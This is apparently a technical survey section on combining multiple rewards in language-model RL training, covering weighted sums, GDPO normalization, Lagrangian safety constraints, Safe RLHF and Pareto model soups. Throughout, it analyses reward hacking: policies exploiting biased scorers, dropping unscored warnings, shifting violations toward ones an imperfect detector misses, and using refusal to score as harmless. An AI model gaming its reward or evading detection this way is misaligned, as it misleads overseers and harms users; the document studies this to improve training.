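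Ichihara and colleagues trained three small language models to translate English into readable Japanese, using the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score as the reward. Readability rose and accuracy fell in all three. The Llama model eventually stopped writing Japanese, since English text contains no difficult Japanese words. A separate judge preferred its output to the untrained model's in 35.6% of cases. When the researchers rescaled the two scores to have equal spread, the figure rose to 68.8%.

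### Why the cheapest objective improves first

Suppose one unit of training raises the pass rate by 0.3 on an easy criterion, such as correct formatting, and by 0.1 on a hard one, such as a correct diagnosis. With equal weights, a unit of training on formatting adds three times as much reward as a unit on diagnosis. Gradient ascent, the usual way to optimize a policy, widens the gap because it trains each criterion in proportion to the reward gained per unit. Formatting therefore gets three times as much training, and each unit raises its pass rate three times as much, so it improves nine times as fast if the two criteria don't interfere. Tripling the weight on diagnosis equalizes the reward per unit of training, but formatting still improves three times as fast. For both to improve at the same rate, diagnosis needs nine times the weight of formatting.

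This head start does harm only if the policy fails to turn to the hard criterion once it has mastered the easy one. In *COPO* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues observe this failure when the reward combines format and correctness. The policy quickly learns the format and ignores the quality of its reasoning. Its responses then earn nearly identical rewards, so the advantages vanish and learning stops.

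Han and colleagues don't test this claim directly. In their closest experiment, a model with 0.5 billion parameters received a reward of 0.1 for a well-formatted wrong answer and 1 for a correct one. It learned the format within 40 steps and then stopped improving, because it could not produce correct answers to learn from. They attribute the stall to the model's limited ability, and a model this weak would probably have stalled even without the format reward.

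*GDPO* (2026) provides stronger evidence. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained models on competition mathematics, giving one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Their smallest model earned almost the full reward for length within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. In a larger model, cutting the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed the share of answers to AIME, a difficult contest, that ran over the limit. That share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25.

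The exchange rate between accuracy and length helps explain this. Under the plain sum, shortening an answer to fit the limit raises the expected reward whenever it lowers the chance of a correct answer by less than the weight on length. Even at a weight of 0.5, the policy earns more reward by giving up 40 percentage points of accuracy to stay within the limit. Few answers should lose that much accuracy when shortened, so weights of 0.5 and 1 lead to much the same behavior.

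### Which trade-offs weights can reach

In principle, varying the weights can reach every point on the Pareto front of average scores. A randomized policy can act like policy A with probability $\lambda$ and like policy B otherwise. Its average scores are then $\lambda v_A + (1-\lambda) v_B$, where $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the two policies' average score vectors. Every point on the straight line between two achievable points is therefore achievable, so the set of achievable average scores is convex. Every point on the front of a convex set maximizes the weighted sum for some choice of nonnegative weights.

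The right weights may be very hard to hit. Suppose a model can give either a thorough answer, which scores 1 for completeness and 0 for brevity, or a terse one, which scores 0 and 1. It starts out giving each half the time. If completeness has weight $w$ and brevity $1-w$, the optimum under a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$ gives thorough answers at odds of $e^{(2w-1)/\beta}$ to 1. With $w=0.55$, 73% of the answers are thorough when $\beta=0.1$, and more than 99.99% are when $\beta=0.01$. A developer who wants an even mixture under the weaker penalty has to set $w$ almost exactly to 0.5.

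Averages can also be the wrong target. Suppose a third, balanced answer scores 0.4 on both objectives. No choice of weights ranks it first, because one of the other two answers always has a weighted score of at least 0.5. Choosing between those two by coin toss also gives a better average, 0.5 on each objective. But each patient receives only one answer and may well prefer the balanced one to a coin toss.

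The convexity argument also applies to the set of all possible policies, whereas training starts from one model, samples a limited number of responses and may settle at a local optimum. The argument concerns only measured scores, so a policy can be on the Pareto front for measured completeness and brevity while leaving out a warning that no criterion covers.

### Pass-rate and all-pass rewards

When each objective is a check that a response either passes or fails, the simplest weighted sum is the pass rate. The alternative is an all-pass reward, which allows no compensation. With $c_k = 1$ for a passed check and 0 for a failed one,

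$$r_{\text{rate}} = \frac1K \sum_{k=1}^K c_k, \qquad r_{\text{all}} = \prod_{k=1}^K c_k.$$

An all-pass reward provides no signal when every response in a group fails at least one check. If a response has a 70% chance of passing each of ten independent checks, it passes them all only 2.8% of the time. About 63% of groups of 16 then contain no fully successful response and give GRPO no signal. An all-pass reward also magnifies a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of satisfied criteria, a perfect response to a ten-item rubric gets the reward only 60% of the time. A softer option, described in the section on rubric training, is to require success only within sets of related criteria.

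A pass rate gives partial credit, but a high one can hide a requirement that programs almost always fail. Yamashita and colleagues trained a small policy to write programs that print "Fizz" for multiples of 3, "Buzz" for multiples of 11 and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both, and tested each program on the numbers 1 to 60. Only 33 is a multiple of both, so a program that gets everything else right passes 98.3% of the tests. After 153,600 sampled programs, the policy trained on pass rates averaged 98.07%, but its chance of handling 33 correctly was 0.03%. Within 512,000 programs, one run out of five with the pass-rate reward produced a policy that wrote fully correct programs 90% of the time, and no run with the all-pass reward did.

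With language models, partial credit has had mixed results. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026), Li, Liu and colleagues compared pass-rate and all-pass rewards on programming problems. For their main 7-billion-parameter model, the pass-rate reward sped up early learning but barely changed the final share of fully correct programs, which was 40.9%, against 40.6% with the all-pass reward. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the pass-rate reward did worse, at 44.2% against 46.4%. Yamashita and colleagues found a clear benefit in one setting, where a model had to solve math problems while following instructions about the form of its answer. When the model could reason first, it met every requirement in 30.7% of cases after pass-rate training and 22.6% after all-pass training.

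Li and colleagues attribute the weak results on code to the fact that a program can pass many tests without being close to correct. One brute-force solution passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time, while a sounder approach with a single bug passed none. A language model sorted the failed attempts into those that needed only small fixes and those with an unsuitable approach. In 36.5% of the 318 problems with both kinds, the best unsuitable attempt passed more tests than the best fixable one. Giving harder tests more weight didn't help, with 40.4% of programs correct under that weighting.

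### The log-sigmoid transformation

Reward models pose a similar problem of compensation, because their scores have no upper limit. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed transforming each score before adding it:

$$u = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $r_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reference response that is good enough on objective $i$, so $\sigma(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}})$ is the estimated probability that a person would prefer the new response to the reference on that objective. If the judgments on different objectives are independent, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good on all of them.

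Suppose one response has a probability of 0.9 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another has 0.99 on helpfulness but only 0.45 on harmlessness. Their raw scores both add up to about 4.39, so the second response's extreme helpfulness makes up for its doubtful harmlessness. After the transformation, the balanced response scores higher, with $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ against $0.99 \times 0.45 \approx 0.45$. The transformation also shrinks the gain from raising an already high score. With $\beta = 1$, raising a probability from 0.99 to 0.999 makes a response ten times as likely relative to others under raw scores, but only about 1% more likely under transformed scores.

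In experiments with a small chatbot, the transformed sum beat the best weighted sum of raw scores at every distance from the starting model. A larger reward model, kept out of training, measured how often responses improved on both objectives. The transformation also reduced tricks that the reward models overvalued, such as telling users to consult a professional. But the transformation relies on the reward models' probabilities, so if a reward model assigns a 99% probability that an invented dose is helpful, the transformed score is also high.

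Later work on GRPO mostly adjusted the advantages instead of the rewards, because GRPO's own normalization interferes with the weights.

### Normalizing each objective separately

Suppose two binary rewards are added together and each group has two responses. In one group the total rewards are 0 and 1, and in another they are 0 and 2. Liu and colleagues show that GRPO gives both groups the same advantages, −0.7071 and 0.7071, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in size. (These figures use $n-1$ in the denominator of the standard deviation. Using $n$ gives −1 and 1 for both groups.) So the response that succeeds on both objectives gets no more credit than the one that succeeds on only one.

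Dividing by the standard deviation gives an objective its full effect when nothing else varies, however small its weight. This can happen often on hard tasks, because every response in a group may fail the main task and differ only in a side reward. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents on simulated household tasks, with 10 points for success and a small side reward for correctly predicting what they would observe next. With weights of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01 on the prediction reward, the agents ended up completing 1%, 0% and 1% of the tasks. Typically, they became almost perfect at prediction and stopped completing the tasks. When Wang removed the division, they did about as well as agents trained without the side reward.

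Removing the division isn't a general solution. When Liu and colleagues tried it on a task where models learn to call software tools, the model never learned the required format. Their alternative, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalizes each objective within the group before adding it:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}.$$

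GDPO then rescales the sums across the whole batch. Before this rescaling, the group with totals of 0 and 1 still has advantages of ±0.7071, but the group with totals of 0 and 2 now has ±1.4142. Liu and colleagues also claim that GDPO produces a signal in a group of three where one reward is (1, 1, 0) and the other is (0, 0, 1), while GRPO produces none because every total is 1. The claim about GDPO is wrong when the two rewards have equal weights, because their normalized values are opposites and sum to zero.

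On the tool-calling task, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO reached 32.8% average accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. On programming tasks with three rewards, training with GDPO led to fewer bugs and fewer overlong answers than GRPO, at similar pass rates. The table shows accuracy on AIME after training for correctness and length, with the share of overlong answers in parentheses.

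| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

GDPO beat GRPO on both objectives, but all three models still lost some accuracy on these hard problems in exchange for shorter answers. When the 7B model earned the length point only for correct answers, its accuracy under GDPO rose to 57.7%, with 12.3% of answers over the limit.

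Other teams have had less success with GDPO. Yamashita and colleagues found that a 0.6-billion-parameter model solved 36.5% of a set of short programming problems after GDPO and 41.5% after GRPO with an all-pass reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of training logs, reports on four variants that normalize rewards separately. None beat a single reward that counted side objectives only when the answer was correct, although technical failures affected two of the four runs.

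One possible reason is that separate normalization gives every objective about the same influence, however reliable its scorer. Suppose four responses have correctness scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0. They are equally polite, but a judge's random errors give them politeness scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.51. GRPO adds the raw scores before normalizing, so the errors hardly matter and the advantages are about 1, 1, −1 and −1. GDPO normalizes each objective first. If the standard deviation is computed by dividing by $n$, correctness becomes 1, 1, −1 and −1, politeness becomes −1, 1, −1 and 1, and the sums are 0, 2, −2 and 0. The correct response with a politeness score of 0.50 then gets the same advantage as the wrong response with a score of 0.51.

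Random errors like these mainly slow learning. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves for a single reward that dividing by the group's spread makes updates noisier as that spread shrinks. A consistent bias does more damage. If the judge always gives longer answers an extra 0.01 for politeness, and nothing else affects the score, GDPO turns that bonus into a full-strength reward for length.

GDPO also makes the exchange rates between objectives depend on how many responses in the group pass each criterion. For a binary criterion with pass rate $p$, the normalized values of a pass and a failure differ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This gap is 2 when half the responses pass and 4.1 when one in 16 passes, which helps hard criteria. But the gap is also 4.1 when 15 of 16 pass, so a rare formatting error can outweigh a difference in correctness.

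*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by multiplying each objective's weight by $(1-s)^\gamma$, where $s$ is its average score as a share of the maximum. With $\gamma=1$, if 95% of responses are formatted correctly, the format objective keeps a twentieth of its weight. On mathematics, this method beat GDPO on correctness in 12 of 15 comparisons, with one training run for each configuration. However, the method depends on accurate scores. If a lenient judge marks 95% of answers as complete when only 60% are, completeness also keeps only a twentieth of its weight at $\gamma=1$, even though 40% of answers are still incomplete.

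### What a better weight can repair

Raising an objective's weight works best when its score is accurate but counts for too little. In the FizzBuzz experiment, the number 33 supplied one sixtieth of the reward, although it tested a whole branch of the program. Developers could raise its weight if they noticed the problem. The larger weight would take effect once some of the sampled programs handled 33 correctly.

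Rare checks are harder to fix this way. If doctors grade one response in fifty at random, a developer can subtract the average grade from each grade and multiply by 50. This gives the right reward on average, but the variance of that part of the reward grows about fiftyfold. GRPO's normalization also undoes much of the correction, because no response in a group of 16 can have an advantage beyond ±3.9, so a graded response with a dangerous error and one with a minor flaw may both end up close to −3.9.

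When the judge for an objective makes random errors, changing that objective's weight can only trade one problem for another. A larger weight gives the objective more influence but adds noise to the updates, while a smaller weight protects the other objectives from that noise but brings this one closer to being neglected.

Raising an objective's weight does harm when its judge is biased. If the judge credits any stated dose, a larger weight increases the reward for inventing one. Lowering the weight to zero removes that incentive, but then the objective has no effect on training. In the translation experiment, equalizing the spread kept the Llama model writing Japanese but did not fix the readability scorer, which would still have given English text a score of 0.99.

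Changing the weights cannot make up for a missing score, because an objective without a score adds nothing to the sum. Putting more weight on a completeness rubric increases the reward only for the items it lists. If the rubric leaves out the warning about blood thinners, the policy may even drop that warning to make room for the listed items.

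## Setting some objectives as constraints

Instead of choosing exchange rates between objectives, developers may find it easier to state the level they require, for example that at most 3% of answers may be unsafe. Constrained training starts from such a level. It maximizes one reward while keeping another score within a limit:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[c] \le d.$$

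Here $r$ is the reward, $c$ is a cost (such as 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one), and $d$ is the highest average cost allowed.

### A weight that adjusts itself

The usual method folds the constraint into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda \ge 0$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}_\pi[c] - d).$$

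For a fixed $\lambda$, maximizing this expression is the same as maximizing a weighted sum in which the cost has weight $-\lambda$. Training alternates between improving the policy for the current $\lambda$ and updating the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat c - d)\big),$$

where $\hat c$ is the average cost measured in the latest batch and $\eta$ is a step size.

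Suppose the limit is 3%, $\eta$ is 10 and the multiplier $\lambda$ starts at zero. The first batch has 8% measured violations, so the multiplier rises to 0.5. Unsafe answers now earn less, and the next three batches have 6%, 4% and 2% violations. The multiplier rises to 0.8 and then 0.9, then falls to 0.8. The multiplier rises whenever the measured rate exceeds the limit, even if that rate is falling.

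If the measured violation rate stays below the limit, the multiplier eventually reaches zero and the objective stops influencing training. A constraint therefore protects an objective only up to the limit, and a policy that gains reward from violations will commit as many as the limit allows. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a simple simulation where an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava. With the paper's preferred method, the violation rate rose toward the permitted 1%.

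In principle, some set of fixed weights can reach any trade-off that a constraint on average scores can. The constraint is useful because training then searches for the right weight, which can be very hard to set by hand.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to a chatbot. Crowdworkers labeled each answer as safe or unsafe after considering 14 categories of harm. They then ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed in 69.0% of helpfulness judgments and 66.5% of safety judgments, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. A reward model learned the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model learned the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. The cost model was meant to score harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below.

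The team trained Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot, in three rounds, and from the second round on added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers. The share of test answers that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Elo ratings based on human comparisons rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons with the original model. These improvements can't all be attributed to the constraint, because each round also added new data.

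A more direct test compared Safe RLHF with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, using GPT-4 as the judge. Low weights traded harmlessness for helpfulness, and high weights did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but less than Safe RLHF did. Safe RLHF did better either because it changed the weight during training or because it reached a good value that was not among the seven.

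### Averages and false alarms

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero, but they limited the average cost instead because they could not guarantee safety for every possible answer. An average lets very safe answers offset harmful ones. Three answers with costs of −4, −4 and 5 average −1, which satisfies the limit although one of them is harmful. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) reports that about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe near the end of its Safe RLHF runs. It proposes replacing the cost with $\max(c,0)$, so that very safe answers cannot offset harmful ones. Giving each answer a cost of 0 or 1 has the same effect.

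Errors in the cost model are harder to fix. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) had people check a Safe RLHF model's answers to 1,000 prompts. The checkers confirmed at least 714 as safe. Safe RLHF's cost model passed only 94, including 86 that the checkers had confirmed, so it wrongly flagged at least 628 safe answers. One flagged answer was a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical".

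Pandit and colleagues attribute the cost models' errors to sensitivity to keywords and training on rankings. When both answers in a pair are safe, the ranking still raises the predicted cost of one of them, and six answers to a prompt produce 15 pairs but only six safety labels. The cost models had classified 85% to 96% of answers correctly on Dai and colleagues' test data, so the error rate seems to depend heavily on the prompts. When the cost models mistake harmless answers for harmful ones because of their wording, the constraint penalizes those answers, which distorts the incentive to be helpful.

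Pandit and colleagues instead train a classifier on safe and unsafe labels and subtract the penalty $\lambda\max(\mathbb{E}[c]-d,\,0)$ from the reward, where $\mathbb{E}[c]$ is the classifier's average harm score, $d$ is the limit on it, and $\lambda$ is fixed. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, exceeding the limit can raise the average reward by at most 1, so with $\lambda = 100$ the best policy exceeds the limit by at most 0.01. This guarantee still applies only to the average of the classifier's scores. On 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests, the classifier rated as safe 106 answers from the model trained against it and 22 from Safe RLHF. Human judges saw a smaller difference on a broader set of 1,172 prompts, where the new model won 59% of the harmlessness comparisons, counting ties as half.

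### Proxy points

Constraints can also stop training from pushing a reward too far. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched the real reply, and the other measured whether the intent matched, for example whether both were questions. The gold reward averaged other automatic measures of wording and variety.

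During training on either reward alone, the gold reward rose and then fell. The proxy score at that peak is called the proxy point. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best pair of thresholds differed from the two proxy points found separately. Fitting a surface to the gold scores from the training runs gave an estimate of the best pair.

Their best method keeps the policy as close as possible to the starting model while requiring each reward to equal its proxy point. Under an equality constraint, the multiplier that weights each reward can become negative, so training penalizes the policy for pushing a reward past its proxy point. In a version with minimum thresholds, the weight could only fall to zero, and the intent score drifted too high.

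The equality method beat a fixed weighted sum when each had 10 preliminary runs to choose its thresholds or weights. It also held up better when training lasted three times as long. Setting the thresholds 10% above or below the proxy points gave worse results.

Finding these thresholds requires gold evaluations, which are scarce for a poorly monitored objective. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that all their methods need some access to them. One variant finds the thresholds within a single training run, which saves computation but still requires repeated gold evaluations. If the objective were the completeness of medical answers, clinicians would have to grade answers throughout training.

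The same proxy point may also correspond to different levels of quality. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) retested the method on Alpaca-7B, with a gold model of 8 billion parameters and proxy models of 0.8 to 2.7 billion. The constraint kept the proxy reward near its threshold, but the gold reward kept changing.

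A likely reason is that the proxy is less reliable on unfamiliar responses. It agreed with the gold model in 75.9% of comparisons when the responses resembled its training data, and in 58.1% when they did not. A policy that drifts toward unfamiliar responses can therefore keep its proxy score while real quality falls.

### Convergence guarantees

Primal-dual training updates the policy and the multiplier together. It tends to oscillate because the multiplier is at its highest just as the policy reaches the limit. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives an example in which standard updates never settle. The policy chooses between two answers, the first with a reward of 1 and the second with a reward of 0. It may give the first at most 30% of the time, which is the starting model's rate. With the paper's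 KL coefficient of 0.05, the correct multiplier is 1. At 0.9 the best policy gives the first answer 76% of the time, and at 1.1 only about 5%.

For such methods, theory usually guarantees only that the average over all training steps approaches the optimum, but developers deploy the last policy. Li, Ju and Shroff use "optimistic" updates, which anticipate the next step. In their language-model experiment, the multiplier update replaces the latest gradient $g_t$ with $2g_t - g_{t-1}$. In the example with the 3% limit, the excess fell from 3 percentage points to 1. The update would therefore use an excess of $2\times1-3=-1$, so the multiplier starts to fall while the policy is still over the limit.

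The last policy provably approaches the optimum at a geometric rate if rewards are bounded, the starting model gives every response at least a minimum probability, some policy satisfies all the constraints by a margin, and training can set the probabilities exactly. For a neural network, the proof guarantees only that the policy ends up near the optimum, at a distance that depends on the estimation errors.

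In a test on Alpaca-7B, with step sizes deliberately large enough to destabilize the standard method, the optimistic method scored higher on helpfulness and safety. The scores came from the same kind of proxy models that guided training, so the test shows better optimization but not whether people would find the answers safer.

Other papers strengthen different parts of the guarantee. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) seeks to provide a formal assurance that the trained model meets its constraint, which Safe RLHF lacks. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves convergence without first fitting a reward model. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy run during training to satisfy the harmlessness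 constraints, even if it is run only to collect feedback. All these guarantees concern harm as measured by the feedback.

### Protecting correctness from a length reward

When an objective is measured well, making it a constraint can prevent the kind of loss of accuracy that GDPO's length reward caused in competition mathematics. Girgis and colleagues trained models on grade-school math problems from GSM8K, rewarding short answers and setting correctness and two format checks as constraints. The table shows the share of correct answers for their method and for GDPO, with the average length in tokens in parentheses.

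| Model size | GDPO | Constrained GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 62.9% (297) | 71.2% (293) |
| 3B | 77.0% (330) | 80.2% (350) |
| 7B | 76.8% (127) | 88.7% (257) |

At 7B, the constrained model used twice as many tokens as the GDPO model and answered many more questions correctly. GDPO might have done as well with a larger weight on correctness, but someone would have had to find that weight.

The constraint also needed each objective's scores to be normalized separately, as in GDPO. When the team combined the raw scores before normalizing them, the 7B model's accuracy was only 73.1%. According to the team, this happened because each multiplier also changed the effective weights of the other objectives.

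### A constraint with an imperfect detector

An answer key catches nearly every wrong answer to a math problem, but a detector of unsafe or misleading answers misses many. Suppose a detector catches 60% of violations and never flags a harmless answer. If training holds the measured rate at 3%, the true rate is $0.03/0.6 = 5\%$. Developers who know the catch rate can lower the limit on the measured rate to 1.8%, which keeps the true rate at 3%.

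The catch rate can change during training, however, because the expected penalty for each violation is $\lambda$ times its chance of detection. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and a violation adds 0.4 to the reward. The policy then loses reward on a kind of violation that the detector catches 60% of the time, where the expected penalty is 0.6, but gains reward on a kind that it catches only 20% of the time, where the expected penalty is 0.2. If training shifts all the violations to the second kind, the true rate can reach $0.03/0.2 = 15\%$ while the measured rate stays at 3% and the constraint still appears to be met.

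The self-adjusting multiplier makes this problem worse. Right after such a shift, a true rate of 5% is measured as only 1%, so the update lowers $\lambda$ and reduces the penalty for violations even further. The multiplier stops falling only when the measured rate returns to 3%, at which point the true rate is 15%. A fixed weight would not have fallen. Deterring the second kind of violation would take a multiplier above 2, but the measured rate does not cause the update to raise it that far.

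Lowering the limit to 1.8% would still allow 9% true violations after the shift. Developers therefore have to re-estimate the catch rate as training proceeds, for example by having people check random answers. In a sample of 200 answers, they would find about 10 violations if the true rate were 5% and about 30 if it were 15%.

False alarms can make a constraint too strict. If a detector flags 4% of ordinary harmless answers, even a safe policy breaks a 3% limit, and the constraint's multiplier keeps rising until the policy avoids whatever triggers the detector. In medical answers, the trigger could be the word "overdose" in a necessary warning.

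### Objectives that should never be traded

Zhou, Chen and He (2026) argue in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* that some objectives should not be traded off against others. Where privacy, safety, legality or truthfulness applies, they want it to override softer preferences such as style, so that no amount of helpfulness can make up for a privacy violation.

Zhou and colleagues also prove that fixed weights can fail when context matters. Suppose an assistant can share or withhold a phone number, and the owner has consented to sharing in one case but not in another. If each action has the same helpfulness and privacy scores in both cases, any fixed weights will rank the actions the same way in both, so they can't lead the assistant to share only when it has consent. A fixed limit on the same scores would fail too, so the proof shows that the scores must reflect consent, not that constraints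 are better than weights. Zhou and colleagues accept that a weighted sum can work once the scores include the relevant context.

An objective enforced with a Lagrange multiplier can still be traded against the others, because $\lambda$ is an exchange rate at every step and the limit permits some violations. If the limit is set to zero, the multiplier can never fall, because a violation rate is never negative. Li, Ju and Shroff's theorem also no longer applies, since it requires that some policy have a violation rate strictly below the limit.

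A stricter rule, like the all-pass reward, gives nothing to any answer with a violation. Girgis and colleagues tried this with a model that plans a car's path, setting the reward to zero if the car collided or left the road. This training lowered the overall driving score from 0.651 to 0.612, while training with Lagrangian constraints raised it to 0.774. Even with those constraints, the car stayed within the drivable area in 92.8% of scenes, short of the 99% target. The strict rule may work better as a final check on finished answers than as a training reward.

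The greatest difficulty is measuring the objectives. Zhou and colleagues themselves describe many of them as partly observable, delayed or impossible to verify at the time. A patient may not notice that a plausible medical answer is dangerously wrong, and a tutoring system can seem helpful while weakening long-term learning. In practice, giving such an objective absolute priority means giving absolute priority to a detector's output. A false alarm then outweighs any amount of useful help, and a violation that the detector misses goes unpenalized. The case for this priority weakens as the detector gets less accurate, even though the harm is just as serious.

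Zhou and colleagues propose treating metrics as fallible evidence and letting the system ask for clarification, admit uncertainty or refer a case to a person. This helps when the system can recognize that a case is doubtful. It would not stop violations that a detector confidently scores as harmless, since nothing in the score would prompt a referral.

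## Searching for Pareto-optimal trade-offs

Weights and limits both require developers to decide how much each objective matters before training starts. Pareto methods postpone or avoid that decision by comparing options without weighing one objective against another. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. For example, an answer that scores 8 for correctness and 7 for brevity dominates one that scores 7 on both, but not one that scores 6 for correctness and 9 for brevity. An option is Pareto-optimal if no other option dominates it, and the scores of all such options form the Pareto front. The options can be single responses or whole policies, which developers compare by their average scores.

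Developers may want several points on the front because users differ. *Bone Soups* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) mentions Bing Copilot, a chatbot that let users choose between accurate, balanced and creative modes. Even a developer who needs only one policy may not know the right trade-off before seeing how much each policy gives up on each objective. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) argues that fixing the trade-off in advance leaves the choice to engineers and makes it less transparent. Choosing among finished policies also helps with poorly monitored objectives. Clinicians can't grade every answer during training, but they could grade a hundred answers from each of ten policies and pick the policy that leaves out the fewest warnings.

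The obvious way to produce these policies is to train one for every set of weights. With three objectives and weights in steps of 0.1, that takes 66 training runs.

### Averaging separately trained models

Rewarded soups need only one run per objective. Developers make copies of the same starting model, train each copy on a different reward, and average the copies' parameters:

$$\theta(\lambda) = \sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1.$$

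They then test several mixtures $\lambda$ on held-out prompts and deploy the best one, which takes no more compute to run than a single model. Averaging works because copies of a pretrained model stay close to each other during this kind of training, but it fails for networks trained from scratch.

Rame and colleagues tested the method by training LLaMA-7B, an early open language model, to write summaries. One reward model focused on completeness and the other on factual accuracy. They compared fronts by the area between each front and an ideal point, where smaller is better. The soup needed only two training runs and nearly matched a whole series of policies trained on different weighted sums. Its area was 0.367 against their 0.340 on news articles, and 1.176 against 1.186 on Reddit posts.

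Each copy trains as if the other objectives were unmonitored, so it can neglect them. For example, an image generator trained for one aesthetic scorer did poorly on another. Averaging the copies can undo some of this damage. It also improved image captions on some metrics that neither copy had trained on. But those metrics resembled the trained ones, for instance in measuring word overlap with human captions, so the improvement is weak evidence about how averaging affects an omitted objective like safety.

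Averaging can also miss the front. Xie and colleagues give an example with two parameters, $x$ and $y$, and two rewards:

$$r_1 = -(x-1)^2-(y-1)^2, \qquad r_2 = -(x-3)^2-4(y+1)^2.$$

Training on each reward separately leads to (1, 1) and (3, −1). Their average, (2, 0), has rewards of −2 and −5. Training once on $0.7r_1+0.3r_2$ leads to about (1.6, −0.26), which has rewards of −1.96 and −4.13 and so dominates the average. Averaging does badly here because it doesn't account for how much more $r_2$ depends on $y$ than $r_1$ does. *Bone Soups* addresses this by training each copy on a mixture of the rewards, such as 60% of one and 40% of the other, before averaging. With equal weights, this gives (2, −0.58), very close to the optimum of (2, −0.6).

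Researchers are still developing both soups and alternatives to them. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) chooses the mixing proportions separately for each layer and adapts them to the context. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) trains a single policy whose prompt states the desired trade-off, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Training concentrates on the trade-offs that the policy currently handles worst. It took 8.95 GPU hours, about a tenth of the GPU time needed to train a separate policy for each trade-off, and produced the best Pareto front on most of the paper's tasks.

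### Multi-objective DPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of responses without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It treats $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ as the policy's implicit reward for a response and fits that reward to people's choices. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) extended DPO to several objectives in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*.

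With two objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, their method first trains a reward model $r_2$ for harmlessness. It then trains the policy on pairs that people compared for helpfulness. For responses A and B, it fits the probability that people find A more helpful with

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta\Delta - w_2\,[r_2(A)-r_2(B)]}{w_1}\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between A and B in $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness. At the optimum, $\beta\Delta$ equals the weighted sum of the two reward differences.

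Suppose 88% of people find response A more helpful than response B, which corresponds to a reward difference of 2, but A scores 3 points lower on harmlessness. With each objective weighted 0.5, the total difference is $0.5\times2-0.5\times3=-0.5$. The policy therefore learns to favor B, even though the training pair marks A as better.

On prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, the resulting front was at least as good as the one from reinforcement learning on weighted sums. Training one policy took 4.0 GPU hours, compared with 13.8 for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning did slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because refusing to answer is an easy way to be harmless. The method also did well on long answers to questions, where the objectives included factuality and completeness. But the scores for those answers came from reward models fitted to the training data, including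 the models that guided training, so a policy that had learned to exploit a flaw in one of them would have scored higher. Each new set of weights still requires its own training run.

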